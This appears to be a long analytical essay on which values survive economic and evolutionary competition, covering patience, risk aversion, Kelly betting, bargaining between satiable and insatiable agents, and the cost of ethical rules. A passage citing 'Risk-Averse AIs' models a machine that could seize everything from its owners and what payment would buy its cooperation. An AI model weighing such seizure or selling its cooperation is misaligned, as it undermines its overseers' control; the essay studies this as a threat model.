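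A group that wants to keep its share should therefore hold similar investments to its rivals, even if it thinks it has equally good ideas of its own. A foundation that put everything into one promising technology could lose its share through bad luck alone.

Keeping an open mind also puts a trader at a disadvantage, though a small one. If all traders learn from experience, those who have to estimate more unknown quantities learn more slowly and eventually vanish. With logarithmic payoffs, one additional unknown reduces a trader's relative wealth by roughly a factor of ten between the 100th period and the 10,000th. A growth gap of 0.1 points would reduce it far more over the same period.

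### Ramsey's conjecture

The philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey had reached a similar conclusion in 1928 for an economy without betting. He conjectured that society would eventually divide into patient families who own all the capital and impatient ones who own none. Becker (1980) confirmed this for the long-run steady state of an economy in which households cannot borrow.

A family with a discount factor of 0.96 keeps its wealth constant at a return of about 4.2 per cent, saves if the return is higher, and runs down its wealth if the return is lower. For a family with a discount factor of 0.95, the threshold is about 5.3 per cent. At a return of 6 per cent both families save, but their saving adds to the stock of capital, which lowers the return. Once the return drops below 5.3 per cent, the second family begins to run down its wealth while the first goes on saving. The process ends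 at 4.2 per cent, when the first family owns everything, regardless of which family started out richer.

Mitra and Sorger (2013), in *On Ramsey's conjecture*, proved a stronger version of the conjecture for a model in which time runs continuously, as it did in Ramsey's own. They showed that the most patient household owns all the capital after a finite time, whatever the starting point. However, Becker, Dubey and Mitra (2014), in *On Ramsey Equilibrium*, constructed an example in a model that divides time into separate periods, where the most patient household returns to owning nothing again and again.

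Impatient families fare better in these models than in Blume and Easley's. Ramsey's impatient families can't borrow against future wages, so they always have wages to live on. In complete markets like Blume and Easley's, they can and do sell all their future income to spend more now. Ramsey's outcome might therefore satisfy someone who wants only a modest way of life to continue.

In both models, an agent's survival depends on whether it is as patient as its most patient rival. If a university would be content with a return of 4.2 per cent and a church with 4.1 per cent, the return will eventually fall to 4.1 per cent and the university will start to spend its endowment, even though it is far more patient than most households. An agent that cares only about what happens after the contest has an advantage, because it has no reason to spend anything on its values until the contest is over.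 Its wealth therefore grows as if its discount factor were 1.

### Where tastes come back in

Blume and Easley's proof needs a limit on the total amount of consumption, and real economies have grown for centuries. Yan showed that in a growing economy risk aversion enters the survival index too. Muraviev (2011), in *Market selection with learning and catching up with the Joneses*, gives an explicit version. For traders with accurate beliefs it reduces to

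discount rate + γ × growth rate,

and the trader with the lowest total survives. The discount rate is roughly 1 − β, so it is low for a patient trader.

Suppose the economy grows by 2 per cent a year. A trader with a discount rate of 1 per cent and a γ of 3 has a total of 7 per cent. A trader with a discount rate of 4 per cent and a γ of 1 has a total of 6 per cent and wins, despite being much less patient. Blume and Easley point out that this has little to do with risk, because it also happens in an economy without uncertainty. A trader with a high γ gains little extra from being very rich, so they would rather spend now, while the economy is still poor. In a shrinking economy, a high γ is an advantage.

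This matters for the survival of values because γ describes part of what a trader wants. When γ is above 1, the good that consumption can do has an upper limit, so a high γ goes with values that are close to satiable. In a growing economy, people with such values who spend as they go will become poorer relative to equally patient people with more open-ended values. Gardeners who spend nothing until the contest is over avoid this effect.

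Envy can also help a trader to survive. In Muraviev's model, traders may judge their own consumption against a standard that rises with the economy. To keep up with that standard they have to invest aggressively, which helps them survive when the economy is growing. If γ is 3 and the comparison has a strength of one half, a trader behaves as if γ were 2. At 2 per cent growth, this helps the trader's survival as much as a discount rate two percentage points lower.

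A desire for wealth itself can overturn Ramsey's conjecture. In *A note on Ramsey's conjecture with AK technology*, Tsukahara studied households that value owning capital as well as consuming. If capital is not very productive, the most impatient household could end up with all of it. This gives some support to the suspicion that agents who like growth for its own sake have an advantage over those who want it only as a means.

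In other models, the link between accuracy and survival is weaker. Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2009), in *Market Selection*, studied traders who differ only in their beliefs. They found that the more accurate trader is sure to win if either total consumption or relative risk aversion has an upper limit, but in few other cases. If risk aversion keeps rising as people get richer, even a large disagreement may lead to only a small difference in consumption.

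### Markets with missing bets

When markets are incomplete, people with accurate beliefs may have no way to profit from them. Blume and Easley give an example with a single asset that always doubles the money invested. One trader knows this, while another believes it triples the money. The two are equally patient and have the same payoff function. The realist saves a quarter of their wealth each period, and the optimist, who expects a better return, saves three-eighths. Both earn the same return, so the ratio of the optimist's wealth to the realist's grows by half every period. If they start with equal wealth, the realist has less than 2 per cent of their combined wealth after ten periods.

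The realist could win only by betting against the optimist, but no such bet is available. The outcome also depends on the traders' preferences. Both have a γ of one half, which means they save more when they expect higher returns. If γ were above 1, the optimist would lose, because feeling rich would lead them to spend more.

Markets for the distant future are very incomplete. Nobody sells a claim that pays out if a certain religion still exists in 500 years, and few courts would enforce one. An agent that plans over centuries therefore resembles the realist in this example more than the traders in the theorem, and a rival whose mistaken beliefs lead it to save more could outgrow it.

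### Newcomers, heirs and taxes

The models also assume that the same traders or families stay in the market forever. Bouché and Pakhnin (2025), in *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, let new people enter the economy without wealth and assume that existing owners do not care about them. The economy may then settle into Ramsey's division or into a state in which less patient people also own capital. Public debt, a tax on wages or a subsidy to capital can move it from the first outcome to the second.

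Taxes on savers can have the same effect if the rate rises with wealth. Suppose capital earns 6 per cent. Ramsey's less patient family stops saving when the tax reduces its return by 0.7 points, and the more patient one stops when the reduction reaches 1.8 points. The more patient family ends up richer, but both keep some capital. A flat tax would not protect the less patient family, because it would reduce both returns equally.

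Heirs are a greater danger to a patient family. Blume and Easley note that if a trader's discount factor varies at random, survival depends on the long-run average of its logarithm. Low discount factors reduce this average sharply. Suppose that one heir in a family of log-utility savers has a discount factor of 0.80 for 30 years, while a rival family stays at 0.96. After those 30 years, the first family has about 0.4 per cent of what it would have had if it had kept pace with its rival. If all later heirs have a discount factor of 0.99, the family will need almost 180 years to catch up.

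Selection can still favour patience if children tend to inherit it. Stefanski and Trew (2024), in *Selection, Patience, and the Interest Rate*, argue that this has happened. They explain the centuries-long fall in interest rates with a model in which patient people have more children and pass on some of their patience. They cite evidence that patience varies between people, persists across generations and is associated with having more children. The model fits the fall in interest rates, but safer property and better banking could also have contributed to it. The people this process favoured were saving for themselves and their families, which is very different from deferring a particular aim for centuries.

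### Whether patient agents have good values

Even where the theorem holds, it shows only that agents with unusual values can survive, not that the survivors' values will be good. Christiano argued in 2013 that selection favours patience, so people who care about the long run will come to shape the future, and that their values are mostly decent. Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, disputes every step of this argument.

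Crawford notes that Christiano wrote mostly of altruists and egoists, and replaces these with people who care about the long-term future and people who don't, because the argument is much less plausible in its original terms. People can be patient without being altruistic. A family may want its descendants to rule a province forever, and many of the people Crawford calls fanatics, such as religious extremists, Nazis and ethnic supremacists, care intensely about how the world will look long after they are dead.

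Crawford illustrates the danger with a standard model from evolutionary game theory, in which a group's share of the population rises if the group spreads faster than average. Benevolent long-term thinkers start with 1 per cent of the population and spread at a rate of 1.5. Fanatics start with 0.2 per cent and spread at 1.8, and everyone else spreads at 1. The benevolent group's share rises to about a fifth, but by then the fanatics make up half of the population, and from that point the benevolent group's share falls.

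The numbers are invented, and Crawford concedes that a fanatical group is unlikely to spread faster than everyone else forever. Fanatical movements have often grown quickly in frightening times and then collapsed. In another of Crawford's examples, ten fanatical groups take turns spreading at a rate of 2, and each spreads at 0.8 the rest of the time. One of them is always growing faster than the benevolent group, which stays at 1.5. The benevolent group still wins, because each fanatical group's average rate is 0.92.

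Blume and Easley's model also suggests that benevolent and fanatical savers won't gain on each other if they are equally patient and make the same bets. With Crawford's starting numbers and equal wealth per person, both groups would gain on the impatient majority, and the benevolent savers would end up with about five-sixths of all wealth. Selection for patience would then preserve whatever mixture of values patient people have now, which is reassuring only to someone who likes that mixture. The argument also leaves out recruitment, which is how fanatical movements have usually grown.

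Fanatics may also be less accurate. Crawford allows that benevolent long-term thinkers might have more influence than their numbers suggest, because they reason better and are more willing to compromise. In complete markets, a movement that bets on a false prophecy loses its money to those who bet against it. But this happens only with beliefs that events eventually test, so people don't lose money this way by holding a belief about the afterlife. In an incomplete market, a false belief that makes people save more is an advantage. Crawford adds that fanatics are more willing to seize power by force, which models of peaceful trade leave out.

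Crawford also doubts that benevolent long-term thinkers would have more influence than short-sighted people, even without fanatics. People who care about the distant future have more reason to hesitate before acting drastically, because they know they may be wrong about the consequences and about their own values. A ruler who reshapes a country's institutions for personal gain has no such worries and may affect the next several centuries without intending to.

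One could answer that such accidents favour no group consistently, while patience steadily raises a saver's share of wealth. But the share rises slowly. If patient savers with a discount factor of 0.96 start with 1 per cent of all wealth, and everyone else has a discount factor of 0.95, the patient savers need about 440 years to own half. Until then, impatient people own most of the wealth and make most of the decisions, and any irreversible ones will bind the patient savers too.

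Selection also favors greater patience without any natural limit. A trader with a discount factor of 0.99 outlasts one at 0.96, and a trader at 0.999, who spends only a thousandth of their wealth each year, outlasts both. A hoarder who never spends anything would outlast all of them, and the gardeners can match the hoarder only while they spend nothing on gardens.

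## Telling satiable from insatiable values

An agent that never has enough, like the hoarder, keeps saving for as long as the contest lasts. Most people would stop sooner. When an agent stops depends on how much good extra resources do by its own standards, which also affects the risks it takes and the bargains it accepts.

An order of monks that wants to keep one monastery going forever has a satiable value, because a limited amount of resources can satisfy it fully or nearly so. A missionary church that wants as many believers as possible has an insatiable value, because more resources always bring substantially more of what it wants.

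### Three ways satisfaction can rise with resources

R is again the agent's resources, and M is all the resources there are. The agent's satisfaction, v(R), is 0 when it holds nothing and 1 when it holds M. If v(R) is 0.6, the agent considers having R for certain as good as a 60 per cent chance of M and a 40 per cent chance of nothing. Satisfaction can rise with resources in roughly three ways.

- With a ceiling, v = 1 − e^(−R). After the first few units there is almost nothing left to gain.
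- With diminishing returns but no ceiling, v = ln(1 + R)/ln(1 + M). Once the agent is rich, each doubling adds about the same amount.
- With a straight line, v = R/M. The millionth unit adds as much as the first.

The table shows v as a percentage when M is a million units.

| Resources held | Ceiling | Diminishing returns | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63 | 5 | 0.0001 |
| 10 | 99.995 | 17 | 0.001 |
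| 1,000 | practically 100 | 50 | 0.1 |
| 100,000 | practically 100 | 83 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The agent in the middle column is the hardest to classify. A thousandth of all resources gives it half of the satisfaction it could ever have, but it still has a good reason to want the rest.

*AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024) calls human values "quite resource-satiable", because we would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1 per cent chance of a hundred. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) gives a similar example about power. Most people would rather be sure of controlling their own life than have a 10 per cent chance of controlling ten lives and a 90 per cent chance of controlling none.

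These choices rule out linear utility, since a linear agent would be indifferent. They don't show that utility has a ceiling, because an agent with diminishing returns but no ceiling would also take the sure galaxy and still want more. A stricter test would offer a choice between one galaxy for certain and a gamble with a 99 per cent chance of a hundred galaxies and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Only someone who could get nearly everything they wanted from one galaxy would turn down the gamble.

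### What having enough does to a competitor

If the monks' satisfaction follows the ceiling formula and they have ten units, they would stake them on a bet for everything in the world only if the chance of losing was below about 1 in 22,000. They also have little reason to work or fight for an eleventh unit. Their share of the world's wealth can shrink to almost nothing without them losing anything they care about.

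What the monks need could become more expensive. The monastery needs land and some protection against robbers, and richer neighbours can bid up rents and pay for larger armies. The smooth formula also understates how much the monks lose by falling short. If upkeep costs ten units and they have nine, the monastery may have to close, so their satisfaction is close to 0 below ten units and close to 1 above. Monks above that threshold will be very cautious, while those just below it, with no other way to raise the last unit, would do well to stake everything on a coin toss.

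A satiable agent can build a reserve against such dangers. Bostrom, for example, imagines an agent that cares about one planet but harvests the rest of the cosmos to defend it. But a satiable agent may have little motive to do this. Suppose that doubling their holdings would cut the monks' chance of ruin from 1 per cent to half a per cent. That would raise their expected satisfaction by about half a percentage point, while the same doubling would give the church twice as much of what it wants. The monks would therefore reject any expansion that itself carried much more than a half per cent risk of ruin.

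### Betting on a favourable coin

The church may end up with less than the monks, even though it always has a reason to seek more resources. An agent that values resources linearly takes risks that will probably ruin it.

Suppose a coin comes up heads 60 per cent of the time and anyone can bet any amount on it at even money. An agent that stakes everything on heads multiplies its wealth by 1.2 on average each round. A linear agent cares only about its average wealth, so if there is no limit to what it can win, it stakes everything in every round. After ten rounds it has a 0.6 per cent chance of having 1,024 times its starting wealth and a 99.4 per cent chance of having nothing, for an average of 6.2 times its starting wealth.

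Now consider someone who stakes a fixed fraction f of their wealth each time. If the chance of heads is p, the logarithm of their wealth grows on average by

p × ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − f)

per round. This is highest when f = 2p − 1, which is the Kelly rule for even-money bets. For a 60 per cent coin the rule is to stake 20 per cent. The investment firm Elm Wealth (2016) gives the example of a player with $25, who should bet $5 first, then $6 after a win or $4 after a loss. According to the introductory guide *The Kelly Criterion*, Kelly was far from the first to think about the logarithm of wealth, but he studied series of bets, where Bernoulli had looked at single bets in isolation.

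The table compares different stakes. The last column assumes 60 heads in 100 rounds.

| Stake | Average gain per round | Typical growth per round | Wealth after 100 rounds, as a multiple of the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 2 per cent | 1.5 per cent | 4.5 |
| 20 per cent | 4 per cent | 2.0 per cent | 7.5 |
| 40 per cent | 8 per cent | −0.2 per cent | 0.78 |
| 50 per cent | 10 per cent | −3.3 per cent | 0.03 |
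| 100 per cent | 20 per cent | ruin | 0 |

Anyone who regularly stakes more than about 39 per cent will probably get poorer, even though every bet is in their favour. People find this hard to judge. Haghani and Dewey (2017), in *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, told 61 young people with quantitative training the odds of such a coin, then gave them $25 and half an hour to bet on it. They report that about 30 per cent of the players still lost everything. Unlike the linear agent, most of these players presumably made a mistake by their own standards.

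A satiable agent has the opposite problem. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), an essay from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses the ceiling formula 1 − e^(−αw), where w is wealth and α determines how soon the agent has enough. On the 60 per cent coin, the best stake for such an agent is ln(1.5)/(2α) however rich it is, or about $20 if α is 0.01 and wealth is in dollars. With $100 the agent bets a fifth of its wealth, which is the Kelly stake, but with $1,000 it bets only a fiftieth. Its average gain stays at about $4 a round, so its growth rate falls towards zero as it gets richer. Forethought argues that such agents would be so reluctant to hold risky investments that they could hardly ever grow rich enough to take over.

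The agent in between, whose satisfaction grows with the logarithm of its wealth, follows the Kelly rule without learning it, because the rule maximises the average logarithm of wealth. So in a long series of single bets, neither the most satiable nor the most insatiable agent does best. As in Yan's result on risk aversion in growing economies, the shape of an agent's values affects its survival even when everyone's beliefs are accurate.

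### When the linear agent can avoid ruin

A linear agent's problem largely disappears if it can spread its money over many independent bets at once. If it splits its wealth between 100 coins in each round, it has practically no chance of losing everything, and its wealth typically grows by almost 20 per cent a round. A Kelly bettor with the same opportunities would also split their money and stake nearly all of it, so the two would behave almost identically. The ceiling agent would remain more cautious. Forethought notes that if such an agent dislikes a gamble taken once, it also dislikes any number of independent repetitions of it.

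The bets have to be independent. If one war could ruin all of an agent's businesses, owning many of them doesn't spread that risk. The linear agent also needs a reason to spread its money, because it cares only about the average outcome. If one coin came up heads 61 per cent of the time and the others 60 per cent, the agent would put everything on the better coin. It spreads its bets only if each one has a maximum size, or if returns fall as it invests more. Bostrom and colleagues also list practical obstacles: private companies may not sell shares to outsiders, a country may depend on one industry, and technology may change faster than investors can move their money.

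A linear agent also becomes more careful if the total prize is limited and the contest is long. Suppose it starts with about a thousandth of everything, so it can grow only a thousandfold. Over 1,000 rounds, it has a more than 98 per cent chance of getting everything if it follows the Kelly rule, compared with 0.6 per cent if it stakes all its wealth each time. An agent that plans ahead would therefore follow the Kelly rule for most of the contest, even though it values every unit equally. It has reason to gamble everything when time is short or when there is no practical limit to growth.

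In a short contest, reckless agents can do well as a group even though most of them fail. If 1,000 linear agents each bet on a separate coin for ten rounds, about six survive on average. Together the survivors have around 6,200 times one agent's starting wealth, compared with about 1,500 times for 1,000 Kelly bettors. After 20 rounds, there is a 96 per cent chance that no linear agents are left. Bostrom and colleagues warn that in a time of rapid technological change, even perfectly diversified owners could be overtaken by an upstart who bets big and wins. That upstart might be insatiable, though few insatiable competitors would have won.

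### Trading a large chance for a small certainty

Satiable and insatiable agents put very different values on the same gamble, so both can gain from trading it. Suppose the monks have a 1 per cent chance of inheriting 1,000 galaxies. Their satisfaction follows the ceiling formula, with R measured in galaxies, while the church's is linear. The church would trade up to ten galaxies for the monks' chance, because the chance yields ten galaxies on average. The monks would accept anything above about a hundredth of a galaxy. If the church already owns five galaxies and trades them for the chance, the monks' expected satisfaction rises from 1 per cent to 99.3 per cent, and the church gains five galaxies on average.

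The same difference can prevent a fight. Suppose the monks and the church would each have an even chance of winning all 1,000 galaxies in a fight. The monks would rather have any guaranteed share above about 0.7 galaxies, and the church any above 500. Many divisions would therefore leave both sides better off than fighting. The Nash bargaining solution, a standard way to choose among them, maximises the product of the two sides' gains compared with no agreement. Here it gives the monks about 7 galaxies and the church about 993.

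| Outcome | Monks' satisfaction | Church's satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Fight with even odds | 50 per cent | 50 per cent |
| 500 galaxies each | practically 100 per cent | 50 per cent |
| 7 for the monks, 993 for the church | 99.9 per cent | 99.3 per cent |

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) propose a similar division between humans and artificial minds that need far fewer resources to live well. If such minds received 99.99 per cent of everything and humans 0.01 per cent, the result would be about 99.99 per cent as good as possible for someone who wants the greatest total well-being. Humans might also do more than 90 per cent as well as if they kept everything, because the total would be so enormous.

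After such a trade, the monks have lost almost nothing by their own standards, even though the insatiable side owns nearly everything and an observer who looked only at shares would say it had won. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Forethought expects deliberate choices about the resources of space to divide them similarly, with most going to whichever preferences have the most slowly diminishing returns.

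A satiable value can survive without resources of its own if somebody richer cares about it slightly. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a state so wealthy that 0.1 per cent of its income would give everyone in the world an excellent life. Giving 0.1 per cent instead of nothing would matter enormously, and much more than giving 10 per cent instead of 1. They therefore argue that in a very rich future, at least a small share of resources should go to satiable values that have some support and no direct opponents.

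Two linear agents gain less from an agreement. If fighting destroyed nothing, each would value 500 galaxies for certain exactly as much as a contest with even odds, so an agreement gains them only what the fight would have destroyed, though this can still be a lot. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, argues more generally that agents with different values may each expect to do better by compromising than by fighting until one takes everything.

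Two groups may also find something that satisfies both at once. If one wants bliss and the other wants wisdom, they might build a society whose members have both. Forethought doubts that this will often work for linear values, because the best use of resources for each side is likely to be very specific. Similar values can make trade harder. Two people who care about the worship of different gods may have less to trade with each other than either has with an environmentalist.

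Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* is more hopeful. It describes people who would each spend everything on simulations of themselves, but who also value another good, which everyone wants, a thousandth as much. If they all agree to pay for the shared good, each gets a million times as much of it as they could buy alone, so everyone is a thousand times better off. This requires far more than a thousand participants, and each would do slightly better by keeping their money while the others paid. Linear agents may therefore have much to gain from trade, but only if something holds large numbers of them to the agreement.

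### What insecure property does to these bargains

*Risk-Averse AIs* illustrates how much trust such deals require. A machine has an even chance of seizing everything from its owners, who offer to pay it for cooperating. If it values resources linearly, they have to offer more than half of everything. If it has the ceiling formula with α at 0.01 and is certain that they will pay, about $69 is enough. If it thinks there is only a 51 per cent chance that they will pay, the price rises to about $394. If it thinks the chance is 50 per cent or less, no payment is enough, because even unlimited wealth can't give it more than full satisfaction.

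Likewise, the monks should accept seven galaxies only if they are more likely to keep them than they were to win the fight. But the deal leaves the church with 993 galaxies, and it could break its word and take the other seven. Shulman and Bostrom consider this the harder part of their own proposal. It is fairly easy to describe a division that suits both sides, but difficult to stop the stronger side from overpowering the weaker one later. To defend themselves, the monks might keep more galaxies than they otherwise need, or they might insist on a third party that can enforce the agreement.

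Threats can also make bargaining a loss for one side, because an agent may demand resources in return for not doing something the other side hates. Forethought warns that if bad outcomes weigh more heavily than good ones, carrying out a few threats could cancel most of the benefit of trade.

### Values with a satiable and an insatiable part

Many people want a comfortable life for themselves and their families, and would also like to do as much good as possible. The first wish is largely satiable and the second may not be. Suppose someone spends x units on comfort and y units on good works, and values the result at

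1,000 × (1 − e^(−x)) + y.

They should spend only on comfort until they have spent about 6.9 units, after which another unit does more good spent on other things. With 5 units they spend everything on comfort, with 10 they spend 69 per cent, and with 1,000 they spend 0.7 per cent. Their values therefore look satiable when they are poor and almost perfectly linear when they are rich.

In a long competition, such a person can put seven units somewhere safe and compete with the rest as a linear agent would. Setting those units aside is a one-off cost, so it does not compound. But the money they compete with then faces the same risks as the linear agent's.

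The timing of a bargain also matters. Forethought points out that people with values like these might get most of what they want if they bargain while still fairly poor, because they would mainly want goods that satisfy them quickly. Once they are very rich and have those goods, they want as much as possible of something else, which makes it harder to satisfy everyone.

The insatiable part need not be altruistic. People might want to own galaxies as collectors' items or fill them with shrines to themselves. Forethought also estimates that the world's billionaires have about $16 trillion and could earn $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return, but give away only about $50 billion. That is weak evidence about people millions of times richer, but it does not suggest that wealth automatically makes people generous.

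### Mistaking one kind of value for the other

A satiable agent can look linear when the stakes are small. Forethought considers an agent with α at one millionth, which is almost indifferent between $1,000 for certain and an even chance of $2,001. From that choice, it seems to value every dollar equally. But a promise of about $3.9 million would be enough to stop it from trying to seize the whole world, even if it had an even chance of succeeding and thought the promise only 51 per cent likely to be kept. A test for whether a value has a ceiling has to use stakes large enough to reach it.

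How hard an agent works is not good evidence either. Rich people often work less for an extra dollar because they dislike the effort. An agent that doesn't mind effort might work just as hard for its millionth dollar as for its first, even if the millionth brings it almost no extra satisfaction. A family that wants only a modest life may also hoard gold because it fears war.

People can also mistake their own wants for satiable ones because they cannot think of anything else to buy. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* disputes the idea that humans would be nearly satisfied with a tiny share, because a richer civilisation might invent new and very expensive ways to live well. Wants that depend on comparison with others can also seem satiable when they are not. A prince who wants the tallest statue in the country needs only one statue, but if another prince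 wants the same, there is no limit to what the two might spend.

A value that is satiable for each person can be insatiable for a group. Shulman and Bostrom point out that if minds can copy themselves easily, keeping a promise to support all of them could use up any amount of resources, even if each needs very little. The monks would have the same problem if they gave everyone who wanted to join a right to a cell.

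## Pricing values that cannot wait: side constraints and process values

If the monks promise a cell to everyone who asks for one, they have to build the cells while the contest is still going on. Someone who needs shelter this winter gains nothing from a monastery that opens in 500 years. The promise expresses a process value, a value about how things go during the competition, so no amount of resources can satisfy it afterwards. The monks may also refuse to forge a will to get more land, even if the land would let them house more people. They would then be following a side constraint, a rule against certain means that an agent keeps even when breaking it would serve its goals.

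An agent with side constraints or process values can't copy everything its rivals do, but it can estimate how far behind it will fall. Its losses can range from almost nothing to nearly everything.

### Four kinds of value that cannot wait

The philosopher Robert Nozick introduced the term "side constraint" in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) to distinguish two ways of caring about rights. A person can refuse to violate anyone's rights, or can try to minimise violations, whoever commits them. Nozick imagined a mob, enraged by a crime, that will kill people and burn buildings in part of a town. Punishing an innocent person might calm the mob, violating one person's rights but protecting those of many others. Someone trying to minimise violations should punish the innocent person, but a side constraint forbids it. Nozick left open whether someone may violate a side constraint to prevent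 a catastrophe.

Only the side constraint puts an agent at a disadvantage. Suppose two political parties oppose bribery. The first wants as little bribery as possible over the next century, so it will bribe its way into office if it expects to prevent more bribes than it pays. Until it wins, it campaigns just as its corrupt rivals do. The second party refuses to pay bribes, so it may never hold office. But the first party can justify almost any number of bribes by pointing to the power it will have later, and it may no longer oppose bribery by the time it wins.

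A side constraint puts an agent at a disadvantage only when the forbidden act would have been its best move. That may happen every day for a trader in a corrupt port, but only once in a lifetime for a general who could seize power in a coup. Rivals who know about the constraint can also create such occasions. If they know a neighbour will never be the first to break a truce, they can agree to one whenever they need time to rearm.

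The cost of caring for people who are alive during the competition depends on who counts. A founder who cares about 50 particular employees can buy them pensions at a one-off cost. If the founder's heirs care about everyone who works for the company in any generation, the cost continues, and it compounds if the workforce grows along with the company. Rivals could also threaten the people the agent wants to protect, so part of the cost arises only if a rival does this.

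Other values concern how people work and live. The bakers wanted their Sundays free, and a guild of weavers may want to go on weaving by hand. They continually lose output because they could have used those hours more productively. They lose less if someone or something else can compete on their behalf. Weavers who only want to weave by hand themselves could own a mechanised mill and weave in a shed behind it. That wouldn't work if they want all cloth to be handmade, because the mill would make cloth by machine.

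Accumulating resources can also itself do harm. If gardeners clear an island's forest to build ships, they can replant the trees later, but they can't bring back a bird that lived nowhere else. Avoiding harm usually means a continuing loss, because cleaner methods are slower or more expensive, though giving up a single destructive project is a one-off loss. A rival can exploit the gardeners' concern about harm by threatening to burn the forest. If the rival would clear the forest anyway, gardeners who care only about the birds save none of them by holding back, and lose the timber. A side constraint against clearing forests would still give them a reason to hold back.

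### Working out the price of a rule

To price a rule, an agent first lists the options that the rule closes and crosses out those it would never have used. For each remaining option, it asks what fraction of its resources, w, it would have put there, and how many more percentage points a year, x, those resources would have earned than in their next best use. The growth lost is

g = w × x,

plus whatever the agent spends on making sure that its own people follow the rule. The growth-gap formula, e^(−gT), then gives its relative holdings after T years.

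The agent should estimate what it would give up by following all its rules together, because the rules can interact. If two bridges lead to a market, a rule against using one of them forces only a short detour, but adding a rule against using the other prevents the trade altogether.

Two hypothetical shipping firms each own ships worth £100 million, reinvest their profits and grow by 6 per cent a year. One will do anything to grow, legal or illegal, while the other has five scruples.

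- It buys pensions for its present crews, which costs £2 million once.
- It pays for cleaner disposal of waste oil. This costs £50,000 in the first year and rises with the size of the fleet.
- It hires extra sailors so that nobody works more than eight hours a day, which costs £150,000 in the first year and also rises with the fleet.
- It pays no bribes. A tenth of its ships could have earned 9 per cent instead of 6 in ports where officials expect to be paid, so it loses 0.3 points of growth.
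- It always ransoms captured sailors. This costs nothing until pirates find out. If they then take 4 per cent of the firm's wealth every 20 years, the average loss is about 0.2 points a year.

The table shows the scrupulous firm's wealth as a fraction of its rival's.

| Scruple | Growth lost per year | After 20 years | After 100 years | After 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pensions | none after the first payment | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
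| Clean disposal | 0.05 points | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Short hours | 0.15 points | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.47 |
| No bribes | 0.3 points | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.22 |
| Ransoms, once pirates know | 0.2 points | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| All five | 0.7 points | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.03 |

The pensions look like the most generous item in the first year's accounts, but they matter least after 500 years. The firm could keep all five scruples for a generation without much damage, but not for 500 years.

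The table leaves out rare events, which are the hardest to estimate. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each year that the rival bribes an official for sole use of a canal, and that this costs the honest firm half its wealth. On average, this slows the honest firm's growth by about 0.7 points a year, as much as all five scruples in the table combined. But there is an 82 per cent chance that no such bribe occurs in the first 20 years, in which case an accountant reviewing that period would conclude that honesty had cost the firm little.

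### What ethical investors have paid

Investors who refuse to own certain companies provide the best measurements of what a side constraint costs. In *The Price of Sin* (2009), the economists Harrison Hong and Marcin Kacperczyk studied American companies that sell alcohol, tobacco or gambling. Pension funds and other institutions that have to respect public opinion owned less of these companies than of comparable ones. After allowing for standard measures of risk, shares in these companies returned about a quarter of a percentage point a month more than similar shares, or roughly 3 percentage points a year.

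Hong and Kacperczyk's explanation was that when many investors avoid a share, its price falls, and anyone still willing to own it gets the same profits for less money. If so, avoiding the share becomes more expensive as more investors do it, because the lower price raises the return they give up, which in effect goes to the investors who still buy.

David Blitz and Frank Fabozzi proposed a different explanation in *Sin Stocks Revisited* (2017). Companies that are very profitable and invest cautiously tend to have high returns in every industry, and many tobacco and alcohol companies fit that description. Once they allowed for these two factors, the extra return on sin stocks disappeared. On this account the scruple costs very little, because an investor can buy other profitable, cautious companies instead. The two explanations differ on how good the next best option is, which is x in the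 formula.

More recent evidence gives some support to the first explanation. Berle, He and Ødegaard (2025), in *The stock market and corporate consequences of the ethical exclusions*, examined companies excluded by Norway's sovereign wealth fund. They estimate that shares in these companies earned about 5 per cent a year more than their risk would explain. Companies that the fund had readmitted earned no such premium, as one would expect if the premium comes from being shunned. The fund probably doesn't cause the premium alone, since a company's share price typically recovers within a few days of the fund announcing an exclusion. Many other institutions avoid the same companies.

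A premium of 5 per cent applies only to the shares that an investor gives up. If those make up 1 per cent of the market, the investor loses 0.05 points a year. The Norwegian fund's estimate is similar. NBIM, the part of Norway's central bank that manages the fund, reports in *Responsible investment 2025* that the cumulative return on the fund's equity benchmark since 2006 is 2.42 percentage points lower than it would have been without ethical exclusions, an annualised difference of 0.03 points. At this rate, the fund would be about 0.6 per cent poorer than an unrestricted rival after 20 years, 3 per cent after a century and 26 per cent after a millennium.

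The total depends heavily on the end date. IPE, a pensions magazine, put the loss at 1.1 points for 2006 to 2016. Only a year later, Arab News put it at 1.6 points in *Norway's $1 trillion wealth fund earned less money due to ethical considerations*.

It also combines two opposite effects. Exclusions based on what a company makes, mainly weapons but also tobacco, have cost 3.51 points since 2006, while exclusions based on how a company behaves have added 1.10 points. Gains were particularly large from avoiding companies that do severe environmental damage, since they may later have to pay for it.

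This gain does not give a scrupulous investor an advantage over a well-informed rival without scruples, who could sell the same shares for purely financial reasons. NBIM itself has made 633 decisions since 2012, separate from its ethical exclusions, to sell shares in companies whose environmental or social problems it considers a financial risk. It estimates that these decisions have added 0.68 points to its equity returns. In general, a rule that only removes options can't make a well-informed agent richer unless other people treat the agent differently because of it.

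### When a cheap rule threatened to become expensive

In 2025, Norwegian politicians saw that the fund's rules might soon bar it from much larger investments. Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft all provide services to the Israeli government, and the government in Oslo feared that the fund's independent Council on Ethics would recommend selling them because of the war in Gaza. The fund held $103 billion in these three companies in June 2025, out of total holdings of $1.9 trillion, according to GlobalCapital's *Norway faces up to the price of principles*.

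That is about 5.4 per cent of the fund. If the three companies beat its other investments by 5 percentage points a year, excluding them would cost the fund 0.27 points a year, nine times the average cost of all exclusions since 2006. If they only matched the other investments, excluding them would cost nothing, and if they did worse, the fund would gain.

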